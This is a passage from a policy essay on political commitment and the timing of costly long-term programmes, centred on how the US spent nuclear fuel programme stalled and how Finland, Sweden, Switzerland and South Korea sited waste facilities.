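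The results mostly agree. A year after a deficit crisis, parliamentary systems had cut the deficit by about 1.5 percentage points of GDP and presidential systems by about 3.4. The estimates imply a cut of about 3.7 percentage points for governments with the fewest legal and political constraints on the executive, measured on a seven-point scale, and 1.4 for those with the most. Governments also cut more when they had more years left before the next election. Governments whose party controlled the legislature responded more strongly to a crisis in the first year, but the difference disappeared by the third. Programmes agreed with the International Monetary Fund had a weak effect at best.

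Alesina and colleagues acknowledge that cause and effect are hard to separate, since a country without a large deficit has none to cut. A better year also tends to follow an exceptionally bad one, whatever the government does. The differences between political systems are more convincing, because such a rebound should happen in all of them. These differences also changed little when the researchers accounted for income, trade and financial development.

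This seems to contradict Andersson and Lindvall, who expect governments that share power to be better at long-term policy. They answer that a runaway deficit is a crisis, and that concentrated power has the advantage in a crisis. The distinction is reasonable, but nuclear waste does not fit neatly into either category. Imposing a site on an unwilling region takes a strong government, but the project then needs the consent of many later governments, and opponents who were overruled at the start may cancel it when they take office.

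### Programmes that every new government can stop

In Andersson and Lindvall's model, a government pays for the investment once, and nobody can cancel it afterwards. But a repository takes decades to study, license and build, and each new administration can stop the work, as one did at Yucca Mountain. If a programme needs ten terms of office and has a 10 per cent chance of cancellation in each, its chance of completion is only 35 per cent. Halving the risk in each term would raise that chance to 60 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, the risk would have to fall to about 1 per cent a term.

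The risk of cancellation also makes governments less willing to start. Suppose a programme takes ten terms, each term costs 1, and the whole benefit comes at the end. With no risk of cancellation, the programme is worth starting if the benefit is more than 10. With a 10 per cent risk in each term, expected spending drops to about 6.5, because spending stops if the programme is cancelled. But the chance of receiving the benefit is only 35 per cent, so the benefit has to be worth about 19. A government that isn't short-sighted can therefore reject a good programme because it doesn't trust its successors to finish it.

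A programme that is halfway through, with five terms to go, has a 59 per cent chance of completion, and a benefit of about 7 is enough to justify continuing. A programme with a benefit between 7 and 19 is therefore worth finishing at that point, even though it was not worth starting.

The risk of cancellation is unlikely to be the same in every term. A programme might have a 30 per cent chance of cancellation in each of its first three terms and none afterwards, perhaps because by then it employs many people who would defend it. Its chance of completion would be 34 per cent, almost the same as before, but it would need protection for only three terms instead of the ten needed when the risk is constant.

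Successors can also keep a programme's money and change its purpose. In 1977, American business leaders opposed using general tax revenue for pensions partly because they expected later Congresses to use it to fund bigger benefits. Jacobs and Matthews found a similar distrust among voters.

### When waiting is the better choice

Sometimes waiting is best for society as a whole, even when parties are far-sighted and their successors can be trusted. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. A government that waits can still develop the land later, but it cannot undo the development. If better information is coming, keeping both options open has a value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

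In Arrow and Fisher's example the irreversible step is the development, so this argument favours caution, although it is sometimes used to justify doing nothing about a hazard. With a toxic chemical, the irreversible step may be continuing to release it. Robert Pindyck (2000), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, sets out reasons both to wait and to act. Waiting avoids spending money on a precaution that usually can't be recovered if the hazard turns out to be harmless, but damage done in the meantime may be permanent.

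Suppose a chemical has an even chance of being dangerous. If it is, it will eventually do $160 million of damage, which converting the factories that use it would prevent at a cost of $60 million. Converting them now would prevent an expected $80 million of damage, for an expected net benefit of $20 million. Suppose also that research will settle the question in ten years and that no damage occurs before then. A government that waits will pay for the conversion only if the chemical proves dangerous, so it has an even chance of a $100 million net benefit. The expected value of waiting is therefore $50 million, which is $30 million more than that of converting now.

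Now suppose that a dangerous chemical would do irreversible damage D during those ten years. The value of waiting falls to $50 million minus D/2, which is more than the $20 million from acting now only if D is below $60 million. In general, if p is the chance that the hazard is real and C is the cost of the precaution, waiting is better when

pD < (1 − p)C

The left side is the expected damage from the delay, and the right side is the expected saving from avoiding an unnecessary precaution. If the research may not produce an answer in time, and the government would then convert the factories anyway, the right side has to be multiplied by the chance of a timely answer. If that chance is one in five, D would have to be below $12 million. "More research is needed" is therefore a good reason for delay only if the research is likely to produce an answer that would change the decision.

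By this test, waiting is easier to justify for spent fuel, which does little damage in guarded storage, than for persistent pollutants, which build up during the delay. Disposal tunnels are also expensive, and a badly chosen site would be hard to abandon. When a chemical has a cheap substitute, as CFCs in spray cans did, the cost of precaution, C, is small, so waiting saves little even if the warning turns out to be wrong.

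The calculation also assumes that a later government will act on the research. If D is $20 million, waiting is worth $40 million with a reliable successor, twice the value of acting now. But if the successor may ignore a clear finding of danger, waiting is worth $40 million times the chance that it acts on such a finding. If that chance is below one half, the government should convert the factories now.

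## How the United States programme for spent nuclear fuel stalled

Spent fuel does little damage in guarded storage, but in 1982 Congress decided not to wait to dispose of it. It gave the disposal programme a deadline, an income and a procedure for choosing sites, yet more than forty years later the country still has no repository for the fuel. According to a House committee's hearing memo reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), American power reactors have produced over 99,000 tons of spent fuel, which is stored at 75 sites in 33 states and grows by about 2,000 tons a year. Naval reactors and weapons production have left another 14,000 tons of waste, mainly in Washington State, South Carolina and Idaho.

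### The bargain of 1982

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act was a bargain between the power companies, the federal government and the states that might have to host the waste. Its main terms were these:

- Power companies would pay a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity into a Nuclear Waste Fund, and would mostly recover the money from their customers. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, all of it nuclear, would pay $10.
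- In return, the Department of Energy would start taking the spent fuel by 31 January 1998.
- The department would compare several sites and choose two. Congress expected the first repository to be in the West and the second in the East, where most of the reactors are. The first could hold no more than 70,000 metric tons until the second opened.
- A chosen state would receive benefits and could veto its selection, but a simple majority in each house of Congress could override the veto.

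Planning two repositories was a sensible way to keep regions from waiting for each other to volunteer, because no region would have to take all the country's waste. The deadline was less sensible, since it left only fifteen years to find, study and license a site and build on it. *The Path Forward for Nuclear Waste in the U.S* (Barrett, Macfarlane and colleagues, 2026) points out that Canada needed about twenty years just to select a site after setting up an organisation for the purpose, and that other countries have taken about as long.

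### How Congress chose Nevada

In May 1986 the department shortlisted three western sites for the first repository: Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Hanford in Washington State. At the same time it suspended the search for an eastern site, arguing that the country would produce less waste than expected. Western politicians suspected that it was trying to protect eastern politicians in that autumn's elections. The suspension ended the regional half of the bargain, since the West now stood to take all the waste.

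In December 1987 Congress amended the law, cancelling the eastern search and telling the department to study only Yucca Mountain. This was defensible, because the expected cost of studying a site had risen to about $1 billion, and Yucca Mountain was dry, remote and next to the country's nuclear weapons testing ground. But the choice also reflected who held power in Congress. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the House majority leader from Washington State, while Nevada had only four members of Congress and no nuclear power station. Camacho and Northey (2026), in *Nuclear waste delivers a political haymaker*, also credit J. Bennett Johnston, a Louisiana senator, with diverting the waste from his own state to Nevada, although Louisiana had already dropped off the shortlist.

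Unlike the loser of a war of attrition, Nevada never gave in, even after the other states outvoted it. When the Secretary of Energy judged the site suitable in 2002, Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed the choice. Congress overrode the veto that summer, by 306 votes to 117 in the House and 60 to 39 in the Senate. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, ten years after it should have begun collecting fuel.

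By that time Nevada had powerful support in opposing the project. Harry Reid, one of its senators since 1987, had become Senate majority leader, and Barack Obama was campaigning in the state against the project. In 2010 the Obama administration asked to withdraw the application permanently and closed the office that ran the programme. Congress has not funded Yucca Mountain since.

Washington and South Carolina, which wanted their weapons waste removed, challenged the withdrawal in court. In August 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear facilities, to continue its review. In 2015 the commission's staff found that the design met the safety requirements, including a reasonable expectation that it would protect the public for a million years, but that the department had not obtained the land and water rights it needed.

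The House memo, written for a Republican-led committee, describes the cancellation as a policy decision, not a technical one. The 2015 review partly supports that view. But the commission would still have to resolve about 300 objections from Nevada and others before it could grant a licence, and nobody has funded the hearings. *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (Holt, 2021) notes that opponents have often challenged American storage and disposal projects on safety, health and environmental grounds. No judge or regulator has finished hearing the challenges to Yucca Mountain. Under the 1987 law, the department may still build only at Yucca Mountain, but it has no money to do so.

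### Why the programme cannot spend its own fund

The Nuclear Waste Fund held $51 billion in September 2025, but the federal budget treats money going into the fund quite differently from money coming out of it.

Fees count as federal income, as taxes do, and reduce the deficit as soon as they arrive. The Treasury spends the cash on other things and credits the fund with government bonds. The programme can withdraw money only if Congress approves it in the annual budget, where the programme competes with others under an overall limit. Barrett and colleagues trace this arrangement to the White House budget office and to later deficit-reduction laws, such as the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act of 1985.

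Suppose a congressional committee has $50 billion to divide between nuclear waste, weapons laboratories, dams and other projects, and the waste programme asks for $1 billion to study a site. The committee has to take that $1 billion from the other projects. Even if electricity customers paid $750 million into the fund that year for this purpose, the committee still has only $50 billion to divide. The fund reached its present size because it took in far more, in fees and interest, than Congress let the programme spend.

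This counts against the idea that a reserved fund solves the commitment problem. The Nuclear Waste Fund is the kind of trust fund that made Americans more willing to pay a tax in Jacobs and Matthews' studies, and the law stops Congress from openly spending it on something else. But nothing requires Congress to spend the money on waste, and the unspent balance makes the deficit look smaller.

In November 2013 the same appeals court ruled that the government could not keep collecting a fee for a disposal programme it no longer had. The department suspended the fee in May 2014, which has saved electricity customers about $750 million a year, or some $9 billion so far. The fund is still growing because it earns about $1.8 billion a year in interest.

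### Damages from a separate account

When the 1998 deadline passed, power companies sued for the cost of storing fuel that the government should have taken. The courts ruled that the government had broken its contracts. By the end of September 2025, the government had paid $12.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites in the United States* (2026). An earlier count by the same agency put the total at $8.6 billion.

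The courts decided that the companies should be paid from the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account for claims against the government, so the damages don't come out of the waste programme's budget or need a vote in Congress. The fund paid out $500 million in the 2024 fiscal year and $1.1 billion in 2025. Officials lose no staff or projects by letting another year go by, but to restart the licence review they would need an appropriation and would have to fight Nevada for it. If the damages came from the Energy Department's own budget, its weapons laboratories would at least have a reason to want a repository. Taxpayers don't notice the bill either, since $1.1 billion is a little over $3 for each American.

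The department estimates that it could owe up to $44 billion more. With what the government has already paid, the total would be about $56 billion, more than the whole Nuclear Waste Fund. Barrett and colleagues expect the true figure to be higher, because such estimates assume the department will begin taking fuel fairly soon.

Congress intended the Act to make the people who used nuclear electricity pay for its waste. They have paid no disposal fee since 2014, while taxpayers in general have covered the costs of the delay.

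### The case for leaving the fuel where it is

The damages run to billions of dollars, but they are modest for an industry of this size and do not prove that waiting is a mistake. They averaged $800 million a year over the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. American reactors produce roughly 750 to 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the damages came to about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, the same as the old disposal fee. The companies also bear some storage costs themselves.

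Storage also has a good safety record. The dry casks that hold older fuel stand on a concrete pad or in a concrete bunker. They do not need pumps for cooling, so a power cut does not threaten them as it would a pool. Even Barrett and colleagues, who want a repository urgently, say the country has stored its fuel safely for decades.

Werner (2012), in *U.S. Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage*, notes that storage will still be needed after the first repository opens. Yucca Mountain's planners intended it to accept about 3,000 tons a year. Because reactors produce 2,000 tons a year, the amount in storage would shrink by only 1,000 tons annually, and today's stock would take about a century to clear. The legal limit of 70,000 metric tons would halt shipments well before then. On this view, opening a repository ten years late would make relatively little difference to how much fuel is standing on concrete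 pads in 2050.

The fund earns more than twice as much in interest as the government pays in damages, but the Treasury pays both, so the interest does not offset the cost of waiting.

A stronger objection concerns sites where the reactor has closed. The Congressional Research Service counts 80 sites with nuclear waste, including government sites, and 26 of the 80 have no working reactor. Barrett and colleagues list 17 closed power plants, seven of them completely dismantled except for the fuel. Someone has to guard these sites, and nobody can use the land for anything else. Nearby towns that agreed to a power station now host a waste store with no closing date.

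Barrett and colleagues see no substantive progress towards a repository in the past decade and a half, and the department has spent little of that time investigating alternatives to Yucca Mountain. Dry storage is a much better argument for taking twenty years to choose a site carefully than for letting twenty years pass without choosing one.

### The Blue Ribbon Commission

When the Obama administration abandoned Yucca Mountain, it appointed a commission to recommend a new policy. Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser to Republican presidents, led it. The commission's mandate excluded particular sites, so it took no position on the decision to abandon Yucca Mountain.

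The *Report to the Secretary of Energy* (2012) by the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future blames the 1987 amendment for tying the programme to one site, Yucca Mountain. It argues that forcing a site on an unwilling state takes longer, costs more and is less likely to succeed than negotiating. It recommends consent-based siting, in which communities volunteer or respond to an approach, then negotiate an agreement that they can enforce in court. It also recommends that a new government-chartered corporation take over from the Energy Department and have direct access to the fund.

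Much of the commission's evidence for consent came from Europe, but it also had an American example in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. This repository in a New Mexico salt bed has taken plutonium-contaminated waste from the weapons programme since 1999. The engineering is easier than for spent fuel because the waste gives off much less heat. Still, the plant makes it hard to argue that Americans will never accept a deep repository.

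The department endorsed consent-based siting in January 2013 and published a draft procedure on 12 January 2017, eight days before the administration left office. Congress did not create the corporation or release the fund. Both steps needed new laws, as the commission had warned, and the politicians who would have had to pass them had found it convenient to leave the matter alone.

### A corporation led by reactor owners

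In January 2026, Barrett and colleagues revived the idea of a separate organisation, but in a different form. Lake Barrett once ran the federal programme, and his co-author Allison Macfarlane chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and sat on the Blue Ribbon Commission. The other nine authors include people one would not expect to agree on much, such as the head of Nevada's agency for opposing Yucca Mountain, a veteran of the nuclear industry's trade association and a fellow of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

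The Blue Ribbon Commission had wanted a government-owned corporation. The 2026 plan would instead have Congress require reactor owners to set up a corporation, NuCorp, and they would hold most of the seats on its board. An independent committee of scientists, state and local officials and tribal representatives would advise the board and report to Congress. NuCorp would have no power to impose a site and would have to sign enforceable agreements with the state, the local government and any tribe whose land was involved. Any of these parties could withdraw until NuCorp applied for a licence.

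NuCorp would receive the fund's interest every year without a further vote, and later the $51 billion itself. The Great American Outdoors Act of 2020 provides a precedent by letting national parks and conservation projects draw on certain federal revenues in this way. A later Congress could still take the money back, but it would have to pass a bill to do so, whereas Congress can stop funding the present programme by leaving it out of the budget.

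The plan has some large gaps. The panel that proposed it could not agree on whether the corporation should make a profit, whether the law should fix the composition of the board, or who should appoint the advisers. Some feared that a board free to choose its own advisers would choose friendly ones. According to *Panel of experts seek new entity to handle nuclear waste* (Barber, 2026), an industry executive complained that the plan lacked specifics, such as how to divide up the fund. The Treasury also reimburses the owners for their extra storage costs, so a board that they control might be in no great hurry. If Congress created NuCorp in 2027 and it matched Canada's pace, it would choose a site in the late 2040s.

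### Interim storage

Both plans include a consolidated store, which would hold casks from many power stations until a repository was ready. The store would be much quicker to build than the repository. It could take fuel from closed plants first, reduce the damages and give railways and emergency services practice in moving spent fuel.

If the government built a temporary store for spent fuel, everyone could lose interest in a repository and the store would become permanent. Congress anticipated this in the 1980s. Under the present law, the government may not build a store until it has a licence to construct a repository, and the store may not hold more than 10,000 tons until the repository opens, or more than 15,000 afterwards. There is no repository licence, so there is no federal store, and the fuel remains in temporary storage at dozens of sites.

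The Blue Ribbon Commission wanted to separate the store from the repository so that the store could go ahead on its own schedule. Barrett and colleagues want to loosen the link between them, but disagreed on how far. Most preferred to limit the store to 20,000 tons until the corporation had a repository site and the accompanying agreements, while others preferred a limit of 100,000 tons. A 20,000-ton store would hold twice the 10,000 tons at the closed plants, but most companies would still be waiting for a repository. A 100,000-ton store would have room for nearly all the country's spent fuel, which would probably leave little pressure to build a repository.

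States also suspect that temporary storage will become permanent. Private companies proposed storage sites in Texas and New Mexico, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the one in Texas in September 2021. Both states strongly opposed the projects. With no repository in prospect, they had little reason to believe the fuel would ever leave.

### Five states come forward

The Trump administration has tried to make hosting nuclear waste more attractive by combining disposal with other nuclear work. In January 2026 the Energy Department invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would make nuclear fuel, reprocess it after use and dispose of the remaining waste. Reprocessing separates uranium and plutonium for use in new fuel, but it leaves highly radioactive waste that still needs a repository.

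States showed far more interest than the history of Yucca Mountain would suggest. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) reports 28 applications from 26 states. On 28 July the department signed memoranda with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho. It said a campus could attract up to $50 billion in investment and create nearly 25,000 jobs. The memoranda are non-binding, according to BNN Bloomberg's *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste* (2026), and all five states had Republican governors. West Virginia joined the talks in September.

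On 1 December the department picked three states with which to draft host agreements, a step also reported by Patel (2026), in *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*. The original five had proposed quite different things, according to Camacho and Northey:

| State | Idea for disposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Boreholes in the Anadarko Basin | Drafting a host agreement |
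| Utah | Interested in boreholes | Drafting a host agreement |
| Tennessee | A mined repository in the east of the state | Drafting a host agreement |
| Idaho | Interested in boreholes, but hesitant about keeping waste for the long term | Still negotiating |
| Louisiana | Salt domes under the Gulf of Mexico | Left out |

The department gave no reason for leaving out Louisiana, according to *Louisiana left out as three states advance in federal nuclear campus talks* (Mckendry, 2026). *Idaho continues negotiations for nuclear lifecycle innovation campus* (Mullenix, 2026) reports that Idaho's talks continue.

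Oklahoma's proposal shows that these plans are at an early stage. Deep Isolation would drill holes 18 inches wide and hundreds of metres deep, and fill them with canisters. Macfarlane co-wrote a 2020 study that found few good places for this in the United States and described the Anadarko Basin as a poor one because of its shale gas and earthquake risk. Barrett adds that the basin partly overlaps with the Ogallala Aquifer, a major source of fresh water. Deep Isolation replies that the study exaggerates the difficulties and that only work at a particular site can settle them. Oklahoma says it passes the company's preliminary screening, but that test is not very demanding, since the company hopes to do the drilling.

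Payment and consent seem to have changed the politics. Portuondo (2026), in *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home*, finds that combining waste with new nuclear projects is weakening the old resistance. Support comes from both parties. Mike Levin, a California Democrat who co-chairs a congressional group on spent fuel, said the plan went in the "right direction", according to Acharya (2026) in *Congress welcomes Trump’s nuclear waste plan*. Nevada's two Democratic senators have proposed a law to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently. Portuondo (2026), in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, describes the proposal as in line with the White House's plan.

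But a state that volunteers to get factories, reactors and jobs may not be committed to hosting a repository. The factories could open within years, while the repository would take decades, so the state might collect most of the benefits and then lose interest in the repository. Macfarlane recalls that New Mexico, Texas and Wyoming were once interested in hosting a repository, but their plans came to nothing. A binding agreement could reduce this risk by making the benefits depend on progress with disposal.

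Congress would also have to change the 1987 law before the department could pursue a permanent repository in any of these states. "The federal government is going to need to move first," a Louisiana official told Mckendry's news service in October. The host agreements will also need the support of new governors in two of the three chosen states. Bill Lee of Tennessee and Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, who signed up in July, both leave office in January 2027.

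## How Finland, Sweden and others chose sites for nuclear waste

Finland set its timetable for nuclear waste in 1983, the year after the US Congress passed its own nuclear waste law. That timetable led to the Onkalo repository on the island of Olkiluoto, which the Finnish government licensed in October 2026. People usually credit consent-based siting for Finland's success, but Finland also had other advantages, and some countries that asked communities to volunteer have done much worse.

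### The Finnish timetable

At first neither of Finland's nuclear power companies planned to keep its waste. The state-owned IVO had bought two Soviet reactors for the town of Loviisa, and the USSR had agreed to take back the spent fuel for good. The privately owned TVO had two Swedish reactors at Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, and hoped that a foreign reprocessing plant would want its fuel. The bids were too expensive, and TVO turned them down in 1979, according to Darst and Dawson (2010), in *Waiting for the Nuclear Renaissance*. The government told the company to prepare for disposal at home in case it could not export the fuel, and in 1983 set these dates:

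- preliminary site investigations from 1986
- detailed investigations from 1993
- a choice of site in 2000
- the first disposal in 2020

Finland's schedule allowed 17 years to choose a site and another 20 to build on it, while the American law allowed 15 years for both. The late opening date did little harm, because the fuel had to cool for about forty years anyway. The deadlines before it kept the work moving. The Netherlands planned to choose a site only around 2100. This reduced the urgency to act, according to *Effective and democratic long-term radioactive waste governance* (Dekker and van Est, 2025), a comparison of ten European countries.

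Finnish law makes the companies that produce the waste find the site, build the repository and pay for it. They pay into a fund that the economics ministry controls but that is outside the state budget, so no parliamentary committee has to release the money each year, whereas Congress must do so for the American fund. The Finnish fund works mostly as a guarantee. Each company has to keep enough in it to cover its remaining work and gets money back as that work shrinks, which gives the company a reason to finish.

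Jarmo Vehmas and colleagues describe the arrangement in a chapter of *The Future of Radioactive Waste Governance*, edited by Arentsen and van Est (2023). At the end of 2019 the fund held €2.6 billion, against an estimated total cost of €3.3 billion. One weakness is that the companies and their shareholders may borrow back up to 60 per cent of what they have paid in (75 per cent until 2021). They have to provide security for these loans, but the fund would lose money if a borrower defaulted and the security did not cover the debt.

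A Finnish repository needs four approvals:

1. The government makes a "decision in principle" that the project serves the overall good of society. It cannot do so without the agreement of the host municipality's council, which therefore has a veto that nobody can override.
2. Parliament accepts or rejects that decision as it stands.
3. The government grants a construction licence.
4. The government grants an operating licence, once the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) has found the facility safe.

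This order puts the main political vote before most of the companies' spending and leaves mostly technical questions to later governments. A later government could still refuse a licence, but it would have to do so openly rather than let the project lapse by leaving it out of a budget.

### How Eurajoki came to agree

In January 1984 TVO, the company searching for a site, announced test drilling in Lavia, a municipality with no nuclear industry, without consulting its council or residents. The council voted against cooperating that month. TVO made the same mistake in Ikaalinen in 1986 and had to give up there too. It had no power to impose a site, so it began asking councils whether they were interested before it studied their bedrock in detail. By the end of 1992 it had narrowed the search to Eurajoki, Kuhmo and Äänekoski.

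In 1980, Eurajoki's council obtained a written assurance from TVO that the company would not bury nuclear waste there, and in December 1993 the council narrowly reaffirmed its opposition. A year later it changed its mind. In the meantime, parliament had banned the export and import of nuclear waste. The Green League, an anti-nuclear party, had campaigned for the ban, partly because the Russian plant that received Loviisa's fuel was badly contaminated. The party also expected that dealing with the waste at home would make new reactors harder to justify.

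The ban left Eurajoki with worse alternatives to hosting the repository. TVO's fuel was already in storage at Olkiluoto and could no longer leave the country. If another municipality got the repository, Eurajoki would lose more than $2 million a year in tax revenue. If no municipality took it, the fuel might stay in temporary storage indefinitely. Eurajoki had come to see hosting as a gain, so it had no reason to hold out, unlike a region in a war of attrition.

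Eurajoki soon had a rival for the repository. IVO could no longer send its spent fuel to Russia, so in 1995 it joined TVO to form a waste company, Posiva, which added Loviisa to the list of candidates. Both towns also wanted the country's fifth reactor, which parliament had rejected in 1993 by 107 votes to 90, after opponents argued that Finland had no safe way to deal with the waste. Eurajoki's council calculated that a new reactor would bring in another $2.5–3.5 million a year in property tax, more than the repository would.

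In 1999 Eurajoki and Posiva made a deal. Posiva would lease an old manor house from the municipality and pay for a new home for the elderly, and Eurajoki would be the only site in the application. The council approved the project in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7. The government approved it in December, and parliament did so in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

The near-unanimous vote in parliament is surprising because the Greens were in the governing coalition and had expected the waste problem to hold back nuclear power. According to Darst and Dawson, the party's success in stopping exports made it hard to oppose disposal at home, and it had gained supporters in Äänekoski who were delighted to see the repository go elsewhere. Posiva had also reduced its application from 9,000 tonnes, including fuel from unapproved reactors, to the 4,000 tonnes from the four existing reactors. Members of parliament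 could therefore vote for the repository without formally voting for another reactor. A year later they approved a fifth reactor by 107 votes to 92, and the Greens left the government.

Eurajoki's council consented to the repository without a referendum. More than 60 per cent of residents supported it by 1999, but a later survey found only 42 per cent in favour and 36 per cent against. Posiva held public hearings between 1997 and 1999 as part of an environmental assessment. It had already decided on deep disposal, and Vehmas and colleagues report that many people doubted whether the hearings had any effect.

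### The licence of October 2026

Posiva started excavating in 2004 and received its construction licence in November 2015. It applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021 and hoped to start operating in March 2024. The economics ministry asked STUK to give its opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline in stages to the end of June 2026. STUK needed more time and published a favourable assessment on 4 August, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026).

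The government granted the licence on 22 October. World Nuclear News gives its main terms:

- Posiva may dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, which will fill about 3,300 canisters.
- It must submit a safety assessment and an updated case for long-term safety within ten years.
- It expects to keep adding canisters until the 2120s and then close the tunnels, after which the state becomes responsible for the fuel.

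The licence is valid only until the end of 2070, Demokraatti reports. Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year, so burying all the canisters would take at least 55 years. A future government will therefore have to extend the licence or grant a new one.

Disposal had not begun by early December 2026, because Posiva still had tests to finish and STUK had to make a final inspection. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected start, but Posiva has not given a date.

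Finland chose its site on schedule but is more than six years late in opening it. The delay looks more like careful checking than deferral. Nobody had reviewed a finished repository for spent fuel before, and Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, and its outside experts have put more than 250 person-years into the project since 2000, according to Xinhua.

### Sweden turns to volunteers

Sweden's programme began with a 1977 law that barred power companies from fuelling new reactors until they had shown an absolutely safe way to deal with the waste. Opponents of nuclear power liked the law because they thought no such method existed. The companies responded with KBS-3, a design that places copper canisters in deep bedrock and surrounds each one with clay that swells when wet. Finland later adopted the same design.

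The Swedish nuclear industry's waste company, now called SKB, drilled in many parts of the country to find the best rock. Almost twenty local groups formed to stop it. In 1985, police with dogs broke up a demonstration at Almunge, near Uppsala, and television viewers saw elderly people being dragged away. The environment minister said that SKB could not go on choosing sites in conflict with local communities.

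SKB also concluded that it did not need the best rock, because with good canisters and clay many sites would be safe enough. In 1992 it invited every municipality in Sweden to come forward. Storuman and Malå, two northern municipalities that hoped for jobs, agreed to preliminary studies, but residents of both voted against going further:

| Municipality | Year of referendum | Turnout | Against | In favour |
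|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storuman | 1995 | 76% | 71% | 28% |
| Malå | 1997 | 87% | 54% | 44% |

SKB accepted both results. Swedish law gives the host municipality a veto over the final permit but did not require SKB to get consent before investigating a site. The company promised to respect a refusal at any stage, and it did so again in 2002 when Tierp, which had no nuclear plant, withdrew. That left Oskarshamn and Östhammar, which both already had nuclear power stations.

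The two towns competed for the repository. Oskarshamn's mayor pressed SKB for more information and a real say in the process, and other countries later copied the town's approach. Before the decision, the towns secured an agreement that SKB and its owners would spend 1.5 to 2 billion kronor on local development, with three quarters going to the town that did not get the repository. In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, because the rock there had fewer cracks. In SKB's annual polls, between 75 and 84 per cent of Östhammar's residents have supported the repository.

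### The dispute over copper

SKB applied for a licence in 2011, but the government did not decide until 2022, mainly because scientists disagreed about whether the copper canisters would corrode. According to standard chemistry, copper does not corrode in water that contains no dissolved oxygen, and groundwater at repository depth contains none. SKB calculated that fewer than one of its roughly 6,000 canisters would leak within a million years.

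In the 1980s a researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm reported that pure water could corrode copper without oxygen. Starting in 2007, he and his colleagues published more experiments and argued that some canisters could fail within a few hundred years. SKB replied that oxygen must have leaked into the apparatus. A later experiment in a Swiss rock laboratory found unexpected corrosion after 18 years, and the two sides disagreed about that result as well.

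In January 2018 the Swedish government received opposite recommendations on the same day. The environmental court advised against the repository until SKB had resolved the doubts about copper. The radiation safety authority recommended approval, arguing that clay and rock would hold back the radioactivity even if some canisters failed. In 2019 SKB dug up two test packages that had been underground for twenty years, and it published the results in 2020. The authority accepted SKB's account of the results, but the researchers did not. The government approved the repository on 27 January 2022, and construction started in January 2025, according to Joule Post.

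In Arentsen and van Est's book, Johan Swahn describes the dispute in detail. He directs an environmental group that opposed the licence and challenged it in court, so his judgement of the evidence calls for some caution. His complaint about procedure is harder to dismiss, because SKB did most of the research on its own design and, as a private company, did not have to publish results that counted against it.

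Some of this delay was reasonable, because the fuel was safe in storage and examining the existing test packages could have changed the decision. Östhammar's council approved the repository in October 2020, while the scientists were still disagreeing, but local consent could not settle whether the canisters would last.

### Paying people to accept waste

Economists suggest paying communities that refuse to host a repository. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997) tested this in *The Cost of Price Incentives*. In 1993 they interviewed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate for a repository for low- and medium-level waste. When asked whether they would accept it, 50.8 per cent said yes. When the interviewers repeated the question, adding that parliament had decided to compensate every resident, acceptance fell to 24.6 per cent.

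Residents heard large offers of $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 per person per year, and the larger offers won no more support than the smaller ones. When the interviewers raised the offer to people who had refused, only one changed their mind. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee conclude that many villagers had accepted the waste out of a sense of duty, because it had to go somewhere, and that payment made them treat the decision as a commercial one instead. Few villagers said that the offer had made them suspect a greater danger, which was another possible explanation.

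This result comes from one village and a hypothetical question. Each person also answered twice within a few minutes, so some may have treated the second question as an invitation to reconsider. The village later backed the project in a real vote, with compensation on offer, but the wider canton of Nidwalden stopped it in referendums in 1995 and 2002.

Later work suggests that the type of facility and the form of compensation both matter. *Mitigation and Benefits Measures as Policy Tools for Siting Potentially Hazardous Facilities* (2001), a survey of Americans by Hank Jenkins-Smith and Howard Kunreuther, found that benefits did more to win acceptance for a prison or a landfill than for a nuclear waste repository. *Compensating for Public Harms* (2002), by Carol Mansfield and colleagues, found that people preferred public goods to cash as compensation.

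The largest real test took place in South Korea. The government had failed for nearly two decades to find a site for low- and medium-level waste, and its attempt at Buan in 2003 ended in riots. In 2005 it offered 300 billion won (about $290 million), annual fees and the headquarters of the national nuclear company to whichever city gave the highest approval in a referendum. It also promised not to put spent fuel there. Four cities competed, and Gyeongju won with 89.5 per cent approval. The lowest result was 67.5 per cent. Gyeongju already had a nuclear power station, but Gunsan, which came second with 84.4 per cent, did not.

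Offering money does not always reduce support for a waste site. In Korea, as in Eurajoki and the Swedish towns, the benefits went to the whole community, and local leaders had chosen to compete or negotiate for them. In the Swiss survey, interviewers told individuals they would be paid for something the village had not yet agreed to. These differences could explain why the results conflict, although no study has varied them one at a time for a spent-fuel repository.

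### Canada and the United Kingdom

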